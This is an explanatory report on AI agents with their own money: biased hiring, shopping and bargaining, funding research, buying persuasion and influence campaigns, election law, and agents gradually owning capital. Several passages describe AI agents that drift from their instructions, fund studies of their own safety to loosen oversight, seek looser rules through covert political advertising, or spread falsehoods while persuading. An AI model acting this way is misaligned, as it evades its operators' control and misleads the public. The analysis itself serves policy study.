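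Agents that hire workers may also develop biases. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which players assign candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs, then learn whether each hire succeeded. All the candidates are equally likely to succeed, but human players still formed biases. For example, if a member of the Tufa group failed as a doctor, they were unlikely to make another Tufa a doctor. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago found that language models were even more likely than people to develop such biases.

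This resembles the "artificial stupidity" of the trading programs, which abandoned a good strategy after some bad luck. Suppose every hire has an 80% chance of success, and an employer stops hiring from a group after its first failure. After one hire from each of the four groups, there is a 59% chance that at least one group is excluded. The employer never discovers its mistake because it never hires from that group again. A human manager can make the same error, but an agent can make it across thousands of short jobs, and rejected applicants may never learn of the pattern.

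Agents can also benefit workers by offering work at any hour and paying as soon as they accept the result. Jobs worth a few dollars become practical when nobody has to spend time arranging them. Many people who work through apps already take most of their instructions from software, but they can find out which company runs the app, which may not be possible with an agent.

### What buyers could gain

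The economic case for agents is largely that they make it easier to find things and agree on terms. An agent could check 300 shops for a kettle, where a person might lose patience after three. Hadfield and Koh expect this to intensify competition, because sellers who charge too much would lose customers faster. They also cite a model by Dai and Koh in which shopping agents don't quite choose what their users want, but push prices down so far that the users are still better off.

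However, sellers can see the same prices as buyers, so they can notice a rival's discount and match it within minutes. Whether agents lower prices therefore depends on who uses them and how many sellers there are. Three sellers, as in the vending contest, can make and enforce a deal to keep prices up much more easily than 50, because in a group that large someone will probably undercut the others.

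Platforms and sellers can also each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents built on language models, according to work by Affonso cited in *Institutional AI*. For instance, if one model tends to pick the first item in a list, the platform can charge for the first place and the seller who gets it can raise its price. Exploiting a bias is much more profitable when a million agents share it than when only one shopper has it.

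More searching doesn't guarantee a better choice when an agent understands its user imperfectly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which agents search on people's behalf for business partners or other matches that depend on many personal traits. When enough traits matter, small errors in how the agents represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting two candidates than by letting an agent search through an unlimited number. Agents should be much better at purchases that involve few such traits, such as buying a kettle.

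Bargaining by agents could save a lot of time, but it creates an incentive to build stubborn agents. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, so a sale would give them a combined gain of $40. If each tells their agent to hold out for at least $24 of that gain, the demands add up to $48 and there is no sale. Either person could make a sale possible by telling their agent to accept less, but would then gain at most $16.

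## Paying for research

An agent that can pay someone to photograph a shop front could also pay a scientist to run an experiment. It could give a grant, which funds the work in advance, post a bounty, which goes to whoever delivers a specified result, or buy computing time for a project. All of these could benefit science, but a funder can also change what people believe without anyone falsifying a result.

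### How a funder shapes honest research

A funder chooses which questions to pay researchers to study. A drug company may pay for ten studies of whether its drug lowers blood pressure and none of whether exercise works as well. Even if every study were accurate, doctors would know far more about the drug than about exercise. An agent that gives grants has the same power, and a bounty narrows the choice further because it pays only for a particular result. An agent might offer $5,000 for a way to make payments without human approval safer, but nothing for evidence that requiring approval would be safer still.

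An agent that funds research also chooses who does it. Suppose ten labs each publish one paper on whether agents keep to their budgets. Five use short tests, which seldom find a problem, and five use long tests, which often do. If an agent's grants let the first five labs double their output, short tests will account for 10 of 15 papers instead of 5 of 10, even though no researcher has changed their views or methods. Donating computing time can have a similar effect, because long tests of large models are expensive and the donor decides who can run them.

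A study's results also depend on what it chooses as a comparison. A new drug looks better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. Similarly, an agent with a spending limit looks safe next to one with no limit, but perhaps not next to one that needs approval for large payments.

Finally, a funder may influence what gets published. Suppose an agent that exceeds its budget in 5% of long tasks pays for ten studies of ten such tasks each. Each study has about a 60% chance of finding no overspending, so about six will truthfully report none. If only those six are published, readers will learn of 60 tasks without a failure, while all ten studies together would have shown about five failures in 100 tasks.

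Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence medical research, including through the analysis of the data and "spin" in the conclusions.

### The evidence from human sponsors

Medicine has the best evidence on how much it matters who pays for research. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers looked at more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

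Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions. At these risk ratios, if half of the other studies favoured a product on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would draw favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The evidence on side effects was too limited to support a conclusion.

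The review found that sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. So even a careful reader who looked only for the usual flaws would miss the problem.

The difference in results may be partly innocent, because companies tend to test products they already have good reason to believe in. But that doesn't explain why sponsored studies were less likely than others to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results.

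The review's search for papers ended in 2015. More recent data come from a single study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Of 303 trials paid for by industry alone, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of 106 trials that combined industry money with other funding. These figures can't be compared directly with Cochrane's, because all the trials had some industry money and trials with favourable results probably get cited more.

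The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. Four reviews are far too few to measure the size of the effect. Serious flaws were about as common in both groups, so here too the standard checks would not have picked out the sponsored work.

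### What carries over to agents

The 1.27 figure is a poor forecast for research that agents fund, because drug companies sell the product under study and often run the trials themselves, with their own staff and decades of practice. An agent has no laboratory and may have no stake in the result.

The ways funders influence research do carry over to AI agents, because they require only a funder that prefers some results and can choose what to pay for. The agent doesn't need to intend any bias. If an operator tells it to fund successful research and it counts a positive finding as a success, it will learn to avoid researchers who often report that something doesn't work, even if they are right.

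An agent could also have more influence per dollar than a human funder, because it would apply the same preferences to every grant, even if it made thousands of small ones. The staff of a large foundation disagree, so a proposal that one of them dislikes may appeal to another. Other agents built on the same model might share the first agent's preferences.

### Four kinds of research an agent might fund

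Whether the funding creates a conflict of interest depends on what the agent pays for. It might fund work that makes it cheaper or more capable, studies of its own safety, work its operator would choose, or public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Truth Terminal has mentioned goals of the first and last kinds. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion* quotes a conversation in which it listed "recursive self improvement", more computing power, "an existential hope lab" and planting forests.

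Truth Terminal's request to Marc Andreessen included $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning its own model. An agent benefits from research that improves it, but it usually also benefits from accurate results. If researchers wrongly report that a new method halves the agent's running costs, the agent loses money by adopting it. The greater risk is that the research succeeds and makes the agent more capable or less dependent on its operator before anyone has decided that it should be.

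An agent that pays for studies of its own safety can gain from a wrong answer. The operator might raise the agent's spending limit after a reassuring study or switch the agent off after an alarming one. Both outcomes matter to an agent with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible.

These studies are the hardest case because turning down the money also does harm. People need to know whether an agent is safe, and few others may be willing to pay to study that particular agent. The operator also controls the records that researchers would want to see. If a study is wrong, it mostly harms people who had no part in it, such as the agent's customers.

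Human organisations already face this conflict of interest. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI safe and might produce findings that are inconvenient for AI companies. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, which totals more than £27 million and has public, philanthropic and other industry backers. Pooling money reduces the conflict if the contributors don't select the projects or control publication. An AI agent could contribute to a similar fund.

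When an agent funds the research its operator would have chosen, the operator has the conflict of interest. If a vitamin seller's agent pays for vitamin research, the likely bias is the same as if the seller had paid directly, but readers may see the name of an unfamiliar agent instead of a company they would have recognised.

Funding public goods, such as malaria research or open data, usually involves the least conflict of interest. Still, these gifts earn goodwill, which is useful to an agent whose operator wants looser rules. A large donor also affects fields in which it has no stake, because researchers move to topics that have funding.

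### Who decided on the payments so far

No agent is publicly known to have chosen and paid for someone else's research on its own. In the closest cases, people chose the projects, released the money, or set the task behind the agent's purchase.

Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's creator, founded the research lab Upward Spiral. Pirate Wires describes its work as a kind of boot camp where AI models, including Truth Terminal, learn "pro-social" values. Researchers ask models to write stories about futures in which AI doesn't ruin the planet or kill people, then collect the stories as training data. Ayrey thinks a large and varied population of benevolent AIs would make it harder for one bad actor to do great damage.

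The evidence doesn't establish that Truth Terminal's fortune pays for this lab. ChainCatcher reports that Truth Terminal's foundation has enough money to hire a team, give grants and buy processors, but neither outlet reports that the foundation has paid Upward Spiral or any other research group.

Ayrey hopes that Truth Terminal will one day choose to become an investor and sit on Ayrey's board. It would then be paying for research into its own behaviour, which Ayrey also wants to do. Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but Ayrey trained the model, so these offers are weak evidence that it decided independently.

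Other cases come from decentralised science, a movement that funds research partly by selling cryptocurrency tokens. One of its agents, Aubrai, learned from the unpublished data of Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Aubrai helps researchers develop hypotheses, the best of which can qualify for up to $100,000. VitaDAO's *Meet Aubrai and his 100k hypothesis challenge for longevity research* states that de Grey selects these hypotheses.

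Bio Protocol's *Aubrai* reports that the agent's developers, Bio Protocol and VitaDAO, paid for pilot studies for de Grey's project to double the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice. The agent had a wallet with "limited transaction authorization". The developers planned to give it "full financial autonomy" in the last quarter of 2025, but the listing records no research payment that the agent decided on.

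Aubrai also shows how a conflict of interest could build up around an agent. De Grey supplied its data, leads the study central to its mission and picks the winning hypotheses. His foundation received 10% of the agent's tokens, and VitaDAO received 22%. Good news about the research could raise the price of those tokens long before another laboratory repeated the experiment. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result, and the project publishes the token shares.

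Manufacturing Chemist, a trade publication, reports company claims that Bio Protocol's agents have generated more than $900,000 in research funding. The agents' wallets are supposed to pay for experiments "once vetted", which suggests some form of approval, though it is unclear who gives it. OpenLabs, a newer Bio Protocol project, combines AI with community voting on what to fund (Miller, 2026, *Revolutionizing Scientific Research Funding with OpenLabs*).

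Agents already make some research purchases without approval on Science Beach, a site where agents and people post and criticise hypotheses. Molecule's *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum* explains that a researcher gives an agent an objective and a wallet. The agent can then buy literature reviews and new hypotheses from an AI service, in sessions of five minutes to eight hours. The agent is therefore closer to a research assistant with a budget than to an independent funder. When a hypothesis does well enough to deserve a laboratory test, the platform's own team posts a bounty for the test.

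Molecule, a company building the site, also reports that agents left running long enough drift from their instructions and go off topic. This wastes some computing time when an agent only posts hypotheses, but an agent that gave grants could move money into a field its operator never meant to support.

The next step would be for groups of agents to run virtual laboratories and commission real experiments. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a system in which each lab has a principal investigator with the power to make its decisions. In a university, the principal investigator is the scientist in charge of a project. But Molecule includes principal investigator among the roles that agents will fill, so a record that the principal investigator approved an experiment would not prove that a person approved it.

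Agents have also raised money for charity. In AI Village, a public experiment, several agents with their own computers work together on a goal. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that in 2025 the agents chose the charities themselves and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Human donors decided on the payments.

More capable agents raised only $510 the following year, against a goal of $5,000 set by AI Village (2026). Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mostly blames a loss of interest among human spectators, who had been the main source of donations. The newer agents also directed most of their appeals at other AIs. One agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. The donations went directly to Doctors Without Borders, so the agents never held the money (AI Village, 2026).

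### Would disclosure reveal an agent?

Many journals require researchers to name their funders and describe the funders' role. This would reveal an agent only if the researcher knew that one was paying. Someone who wins a bounty may know nothing about the payer except a blockchain address. A grant from a foundation like Truth Terminal's would appear under the foundation's name, which need not mention an AI. An operator who wanted to hide could pay through a front organisation.

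Universities may do better with large grants, because they normally require a legal entity to sign the contract and can ask who is behind it. The office that asks might never learn of a bounty paid to a scientist's personal wallet or free computing time given to a student.

Enforcing disclosure rules is a problem even with ordinary sponsors. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open reporting of clinical trials, notes that medical journals often fail to enforce the rules on disclosing a sponsor's role. When an agent funds research, a useful disclosure would have to name both the agent and its operator, and state who chose the project and whether the funder could block publication.

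Disclosure also lets researchers measure bias across a whole field. They could compare thousands of sponsored and independent medical trials only because, as *Epistemic Corruption* points out, most trial reports declare their funding. If agents paid for many studies anonymously, researchers couldn't tell which studies were sponsored and which were independent, and a bias as large as the one in medicine might go unnoticed.

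But naming the funder doesn't remove the bias. Drug companies' names were on most of the trials in which researchers found it. Readers who know the sponsor can be more sceptical, but they need the data to check the result. Only five of the 409 industry-funded trials in the study of highly cited research simply made their data available to others.

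## Paying to reach and persuade people

An agent can also try to change public opinion directly, which requires writing a message, getting people to see it and changing some of their minds. AI has made the writing very cheap, but attention still costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. Each conversation cost about five cents to run and $3.63 in ads to find the participant, so ads made up about 99% of the total.

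### What an agent could buy

Advertising is the simplest purchase. The buyer chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform auctions the space. A promoted post is an ordinary post that someone pays the platform to show to more people. In a paid endorsement, a person with a following recommends a product or idea for a fee. A sponsor funds a creator, publication or event more generally, and may influence its topics without dictating any message. Lobbying means paying people to persuade officials, a small group whose decisions affect everyone else.

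Endorsements and sponsorship can buy some of the trust that an audience has in a creator. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. The main group could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. Compared with people who followed non-political creators, their policy views moved to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, so this is a small shift, but it is larger than campaign outreach usually achieves.)

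Some of these creators mostly made videos about subjects like food or fashion. They had also made about ten videos each on issues such as climate change, through a fellowship that resembles sponsorship. They shifted policy views about as much as the openly political creators did, with far fewer political videos. The researchers paid viewers for their attention, which a sponsor normally can't do. But Chmel and colleagues expect people to feel closer to creators they chose themselves, so the real influence could be larger.

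### What $100,000 buys

COMPETE, which buys ads for Democratic campaigns, paid an average of about $16 per thousand views for videos on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, according to its *Streaming & Digital price trends to know for 2026* (2026). Prices in individual campaigns ranged from $12 to $65. At $16, $100,000 buys 6.25 million views, though many will be repeat views by the same people. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, gives an average of $18.20 per thousand views for Facebook ads of all kinds aimed at Americans in 2026.

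The largest effects in research on AI persuasion come from conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

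The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by one point after the covert persuasion, and the one-point shift could be due to chance.

A view of a real ad is far less persuasive than the open conversation. If the two worked equally well, $100,000 of ads would change 1.3 million minds. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 American election. More than 60,000 people took part, and removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates. The best estimate is that a thousand views gained a candidate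 0.35 net votes, counting a voter who switches sides as two, but this isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

An agent could instead use the $100,000 to recruit people for conversations. Chen and colleagues assume that 5% of people have a changed opinion about a month after a conversation, as in their survey experiment. The table uses these estimates.

| Purchase | Price | What $100,000 buys | Rough effect |
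|---|---|---|---|
| Video ads on Facebook and Instagram | $16 per thousand views | 6.25 million views | 2,200 net votes (plausibly from none to 4,700) |
| Conversations with people who respond to an ad | $3.68 each | 27,000 conversations | 1,400 changed opinions |
| The same, with a $1 reward for taking part | $2.64 each | 38,000 conversations | 1,900 changed opinions |

The rows measure different things, and a vote for president is much harder to change than an opinion about college fees for immigrants, one of the topics Chen and colleagues used. The conversation figures are probably too high, because people who came from Meta's ads seemed less engaged or less open to persuasion than the paid survey participants. Recruiting enough people through ads would also be hard, since only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the ad with the reward wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

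So $100,000 might change a few thousand minds, or hardly any. That would be a tiny share of the spending in a national election, since American campaigns and their allies spent $1.6 billion on digital ads in 2020. But 2,000 votes could decide a local election, and COMPETE paid some of its lowest prices in local races with little competition. An agent with a modest balance would have the most influence where few others are spending, as in the market for a new memecoin.

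### Why a conversation persuades more than a view

Messages persuade people less as ads than in survey experiments, mainly because ads get less attention. People in survey experiments have agreed to read or watch something, while people who see an ad on their phone can scroll past it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's persuasive effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

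The gap between campaign videos and chatbots is much smaller when everyone has to give them their attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that a campaign-style video raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points.

The remaining difference comes from the conversation itself, where a chatbot can answer a particular person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later. Models persuaded more people when they made more factual claims, but the methods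 that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An agent that learns from its results could therefore start spreading falsehoods without being told to lie.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on people's political behaviour as well as on their opinions.

Even a company with a popular chatbot can't easily use it to persuade people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People in this group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it. An agent that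 buys ads is at a greater disadvantage because it has no users yet.

### When attention pays for more attention

Paying for attention can bring in more money. Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote new tokens based on them. When a token's price rises, more people hear about it and some of them buy, which raises the price again. Truth Terminal's fortune grew this way. An agent that controlled its own funds could also spend its gains on ads.

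How long this loop lasts depends on how much each dollar of advertising brings in. Suppose an agent spends $100,000 on ads and gets back 69 cents per dollar. It can then spend $69,000, then about $48,000, and so on, until it has spent about $320,000 in total and the money is gone. If it got back $1.20 per dollar, its spending would grow by 20% each round, from $100,000 to more than $600,000 after ten rounds.

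Political campaigns already spend money on ads to raise more money. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations. The study's best estimate is that each dollar of presidential advertising brought in 69 cents in donations, but the data are compatible with anything from no gain to $2.21. Even with tens of thousands of participants, the researchers couldn't tell whether the ads paid for themselves.

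Several things can break the loop. The people who are easiest to persuade tend to respond first, so later ads earn less. Platforms can close an agent's account, and ad prices rise when rivals bid for the same audience. Attention may also depend on a belief that is easily shaken. Lazar recounts that the price of GOAT plummeted when someone saw a spelling mistake and wrongly concluded that Truth Terminal wasn't really an AI. If a person has to approve each payment, they can also stop the loop by refusing to buy more ads.

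### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

People already use AI to help run influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators set up a front called the Social Research Center, supposedly to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of the center's material. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

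The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets ran or reprinted nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. The Iranian articles reached readers because editors published them in outlets that already had an audience. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, similarly concludes that AI-assisted campaigns still have trouble reaching real audiences. A thousand comments cost almost nothing to write,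 but they come from accounts that nobody follows.

An agent with its own budget could buy such an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts with invented identities that encouraged an influencer who criticised the United States. An agent could sponsor the influencer instead. It could also test hundreds of versions of an ad each day and move its budget to whichever worked best. Human campaigns can do all of this too, and they pay the same $16 per thousand views as an agent.

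The larger difference is that no person has to decide what the campaign promotes. An agent told to raise the price of a token, or to win looser rules for itself, might choose political advertising without its operator knowing. There would also be fewer people to notice or object. According to NPR, the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Those reports, which an agent with no superiors would not need to write, helped OpenAI learn what the operators were doing.

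### What the law requires of whoever pays

US federal law bans foreign nationals from donating to or spending on elections. Companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, but they may pay for their own ads if they don't coordinate with a campaign. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. Campaigns must try to identify and report anyone who gives more than $200, and they may not keep more than $50 of an anonymous cash donation. Registered lobbyists must name their clients.

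In Britain, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 allows a party to accept a donation of more than £500 only from a permitted donor, such as a person on a British electoral register, a trade union or a company that is registered and does business in the country. If the party can't establish who the donor is, it can't keep the money.

Identity checks for political advertisers come partly from law and partly from the platforms. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political ads to name their sponsor and barred most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU because of these rules. In the United States, federal rules require many election ads to state who paid for them, while Meta's own policy requires advertisers to prove their identity before they run ads about elections or social issues.

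Other laws require people to be told when they are dealing with an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots to design them so that people are informed of this, unless it is obvious. A 2018 California law forbids a person to use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

These laws depend on there being a person or organisation behind every payment and bot. The American rules don't clearly cover an agent without an owner. It has no nationality, so it isn't a foreign national, and federal election law defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another group of people. The Californian law likewise applies to a person who uses a bot. A court would probably look for whoever started the agent, but it might not find anyone. The British list is clearer. An agent is not on it, so a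 party must refuse its money. A British company might still qualify even if an agent makes its decisions.

The existing bans on anonymous payment already largely cover donations by such an agent. An agent that can't name a lawful donor can't make a large donation, and the authorities can punish the campaign that takes the money even if they never find the payer. Meta's identity check similarly prevents a payer without an identity document from buying the ad.

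The reply is weaker when the agent reaches the public through a real person or organisation. The Social Research Center had real employees, and an organisation like it might pass an identity check. Giving money in someone else's name is illegal in American federal elections, but investigators have to discover it before they can act. Election law also doesn't cover many kinds of persuasion, such as promoting a token or sponsoring a creator who discusses AI policy. Even when an American campaign pays a creator for an endorsement, federal election rules generally don't require the creator to tell followers, although the campaign must report the payment.

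Rules that require an AI to identify itself may do little to weaken its influence. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI changed opinions as much as one that claimed to be human.

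## What changes if agents hold much of the capital

An agent with $100,000 has little influence over a national election or a large market. Agents would matter far more if together they held a large part of the world's capital, meaning assets that produce income, such as machines, land and company shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy in this way through ordinary business decisions, without any AI trying to seize power.

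### Why production follows what people want

People steer an economy by choosing where to work, what to buy and where to put their savings. Shops sell coffee because people with wages want it, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People sometimes use this power deliberately, in strikes and boycotts, but most of their influence is unplanned. Firms need customers and workers, so they have to offer products people want and wages they will accept.

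Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce the economy's need for human workers and customers. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't. Wages then fall, people have less to spend, and AI systems make more of the decisions about what to buy and build. Suppose a data centre run by agents offers more for a valley's water and electricity than the farmers can pay. The suppliers sell to the data centre, and food becomes more expensive. If the agents, without meaning any harm, spend their profits on another data centre, farmers in the next valley face the same problem.

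Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe outcome, *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because agents outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this case with one in which some essential tasks still need people. In its model, those tasks become the bottleneck, so wages keep a stable share of income in the long run. Labour's share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that current labour-market evidence suggests people are changing jobs and tasks, and does not support the claim that human work is disappearing. This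 is reassuring about the present, but it is a weak guide to the effects of more capable AI.

The claim that production follows money is harder to dispute, since markets already neglect people who can't pay. Governments could tax agents' income and give the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labour. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison and urges governments to introduce one before they lose the incentive. This outcome isn't automatic, since Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, which supports the advice to act early.

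Finally, people would have to let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds up the process, and leave out the conflict and political resistance that major technologies usually provoke. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth against it, while countries that restrict AI risk falling behind others.

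### Owning capital or only managing it

Economists usually assume that AI agents work for someone. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), for example, describe agents as pursuing goals "on behalf of human principals". If an agent manages a pension fund, it may decide which factories get built, but the pensioners still receive the income and choose what to buy with it.

If agents owned the capital, people would lose that second kind of influence too. Suppose people's consumption accounts for $70 of every $100 spent. If agents received half of all income and spent it only on equipment and computing power, while people kept spending the same fraction of their own income, that $70 would fall to $35.

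Agents can't easily own most kinds of capital today. A wallet can hold stablecoins without a legal owner, but stablecoins usually pay their holders no interest, and registers of land and company shares list people or organisations. An agent would need a company to hold land or shares for it, ideally one without human shareholders, which Argentina's 2026 bill would permit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends companies run by AI, points out that human owners whose goals differ from the AI's won't be inclined to let it spend the company's assets on its own aims.

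If the legal owners of capital never withdraw money, question a decision or replace the agent managing it, the capital grows much as it would if the agent owned it. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI could gain this kind of control if managers handed it over to increase profits, if the law let AI sign contracts for a company, or if AI worked through front men. They also observe that a country's inhabitants lose the same income whether it goes to foreign owners or to an autonomous AI.

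### How long it would take to own half

Suppose agents own 0.1% of all capital, so people own 999 times as much. If the agents' capital grows by 10% a year and human-owned capital by 4%, the agents catch up by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.058, each year. The time they need to own half is therefore

ln(999) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.04) ≈ 123 years.

If the agents' capital grows by 30% a year, the yearly factor is 1.25 and they need about 31 years.

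| Years from the start | Agents' share at 10% against 4% | Agents' share at 30% against 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 123 | 50% | over 99.9% |

In the slower case, the agents still own less than 2% after 50 years. Their share alone might not cause concern, so the growth rates are a better warning. Even if the agents started with ten times as much capital, they would need 82 years at the lower rate.

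A starting share of 0.1% is also far more than agents have now. If private wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion, 0.1% of it is $500 billion. Truth Terminal's wallet was once worth $38 million on paper. Starting from that amount, agents would need about 290 years at 10% growth and 73 years at 30%.

People needn't become poorer in the meantime. Over 123 years at 4%, human-owned capital grows about 125-fold, so people would become much wealthier even as they lost power relative to AI. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar "dual" economy in which people and AI both accumulate capital and the AI-owned share approaches 100%. This lasts only as long as the AI respects human property rights, and they warn that competition for energy, land or minerals could end that respect.

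### What could widen or close the gap

Agents could save more than people do. Suppose everyone earns a 7% annual return, but people spend three percentage points of it on living, so their capital grows by 4% a year. If agents reinvest everything, their capital grows by 7% a year, and their share of all capital rises from 0.1% to half in about 243 years. Agents do have running costs, but for a rich agent these are small. Spending $40 a day uses about 0.015% of a $100 million fortune each year.

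An agent also has no heirs. This could help a single agent build a larger fortune than any family, because families divide their wealth among children. But the divided wealth still belongs to people, so inheritance slows the growth of human-owned capital only if the heirs spend more than their parents did.

Faster trading is a less convincing reason for a lasting gap. Trading profits come largely from other traders, and as agents' share grows, they increasingly trade with each other. In the faster example, the world's total capital would be growing by about 17% a year by the time agents owned half. Trading can't produce that growth. For agents to reach half that quickly would take something like robots and computers that rapidly build more of themselves, or a large transfer of existing property from people to agents.

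The simplest way to stop agents' capital from outgrowing human-owned capital is for owners to withdraw some of the profits. If an agent's capital earns 10% a year and its owner withdraws six percentage points of that, the capital grows by 4%, no faster than human-owned capital. A government could have the same effect by taxing the gains at 60%, or at 87% if they were 30% a year. Growiec and colleagues warn that owners may move capital abroad to avoid such taxes, so countries would need to cooperate. They also expect a tax on AI use to matter less over time, because income would shift from AI software to the computers and robots it runs on. They favour taxing that physical capital and sharing the proceeds, or giving everyone a stake in it that they can't sell.

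Competition would reduce agents' returns, since rivals can rent the same models and charge less. But the savings may go to the owners of scarce chips and power plants, which agents with enough money could buy.

Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting the assets AI may own and measuring how much it spends without supervision. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more income it costs them.

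### When market prices restrain an agent

An agent that manages a firm for human owners may still use the firm's resources for purposes other than theirs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether market prices would discourage this. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

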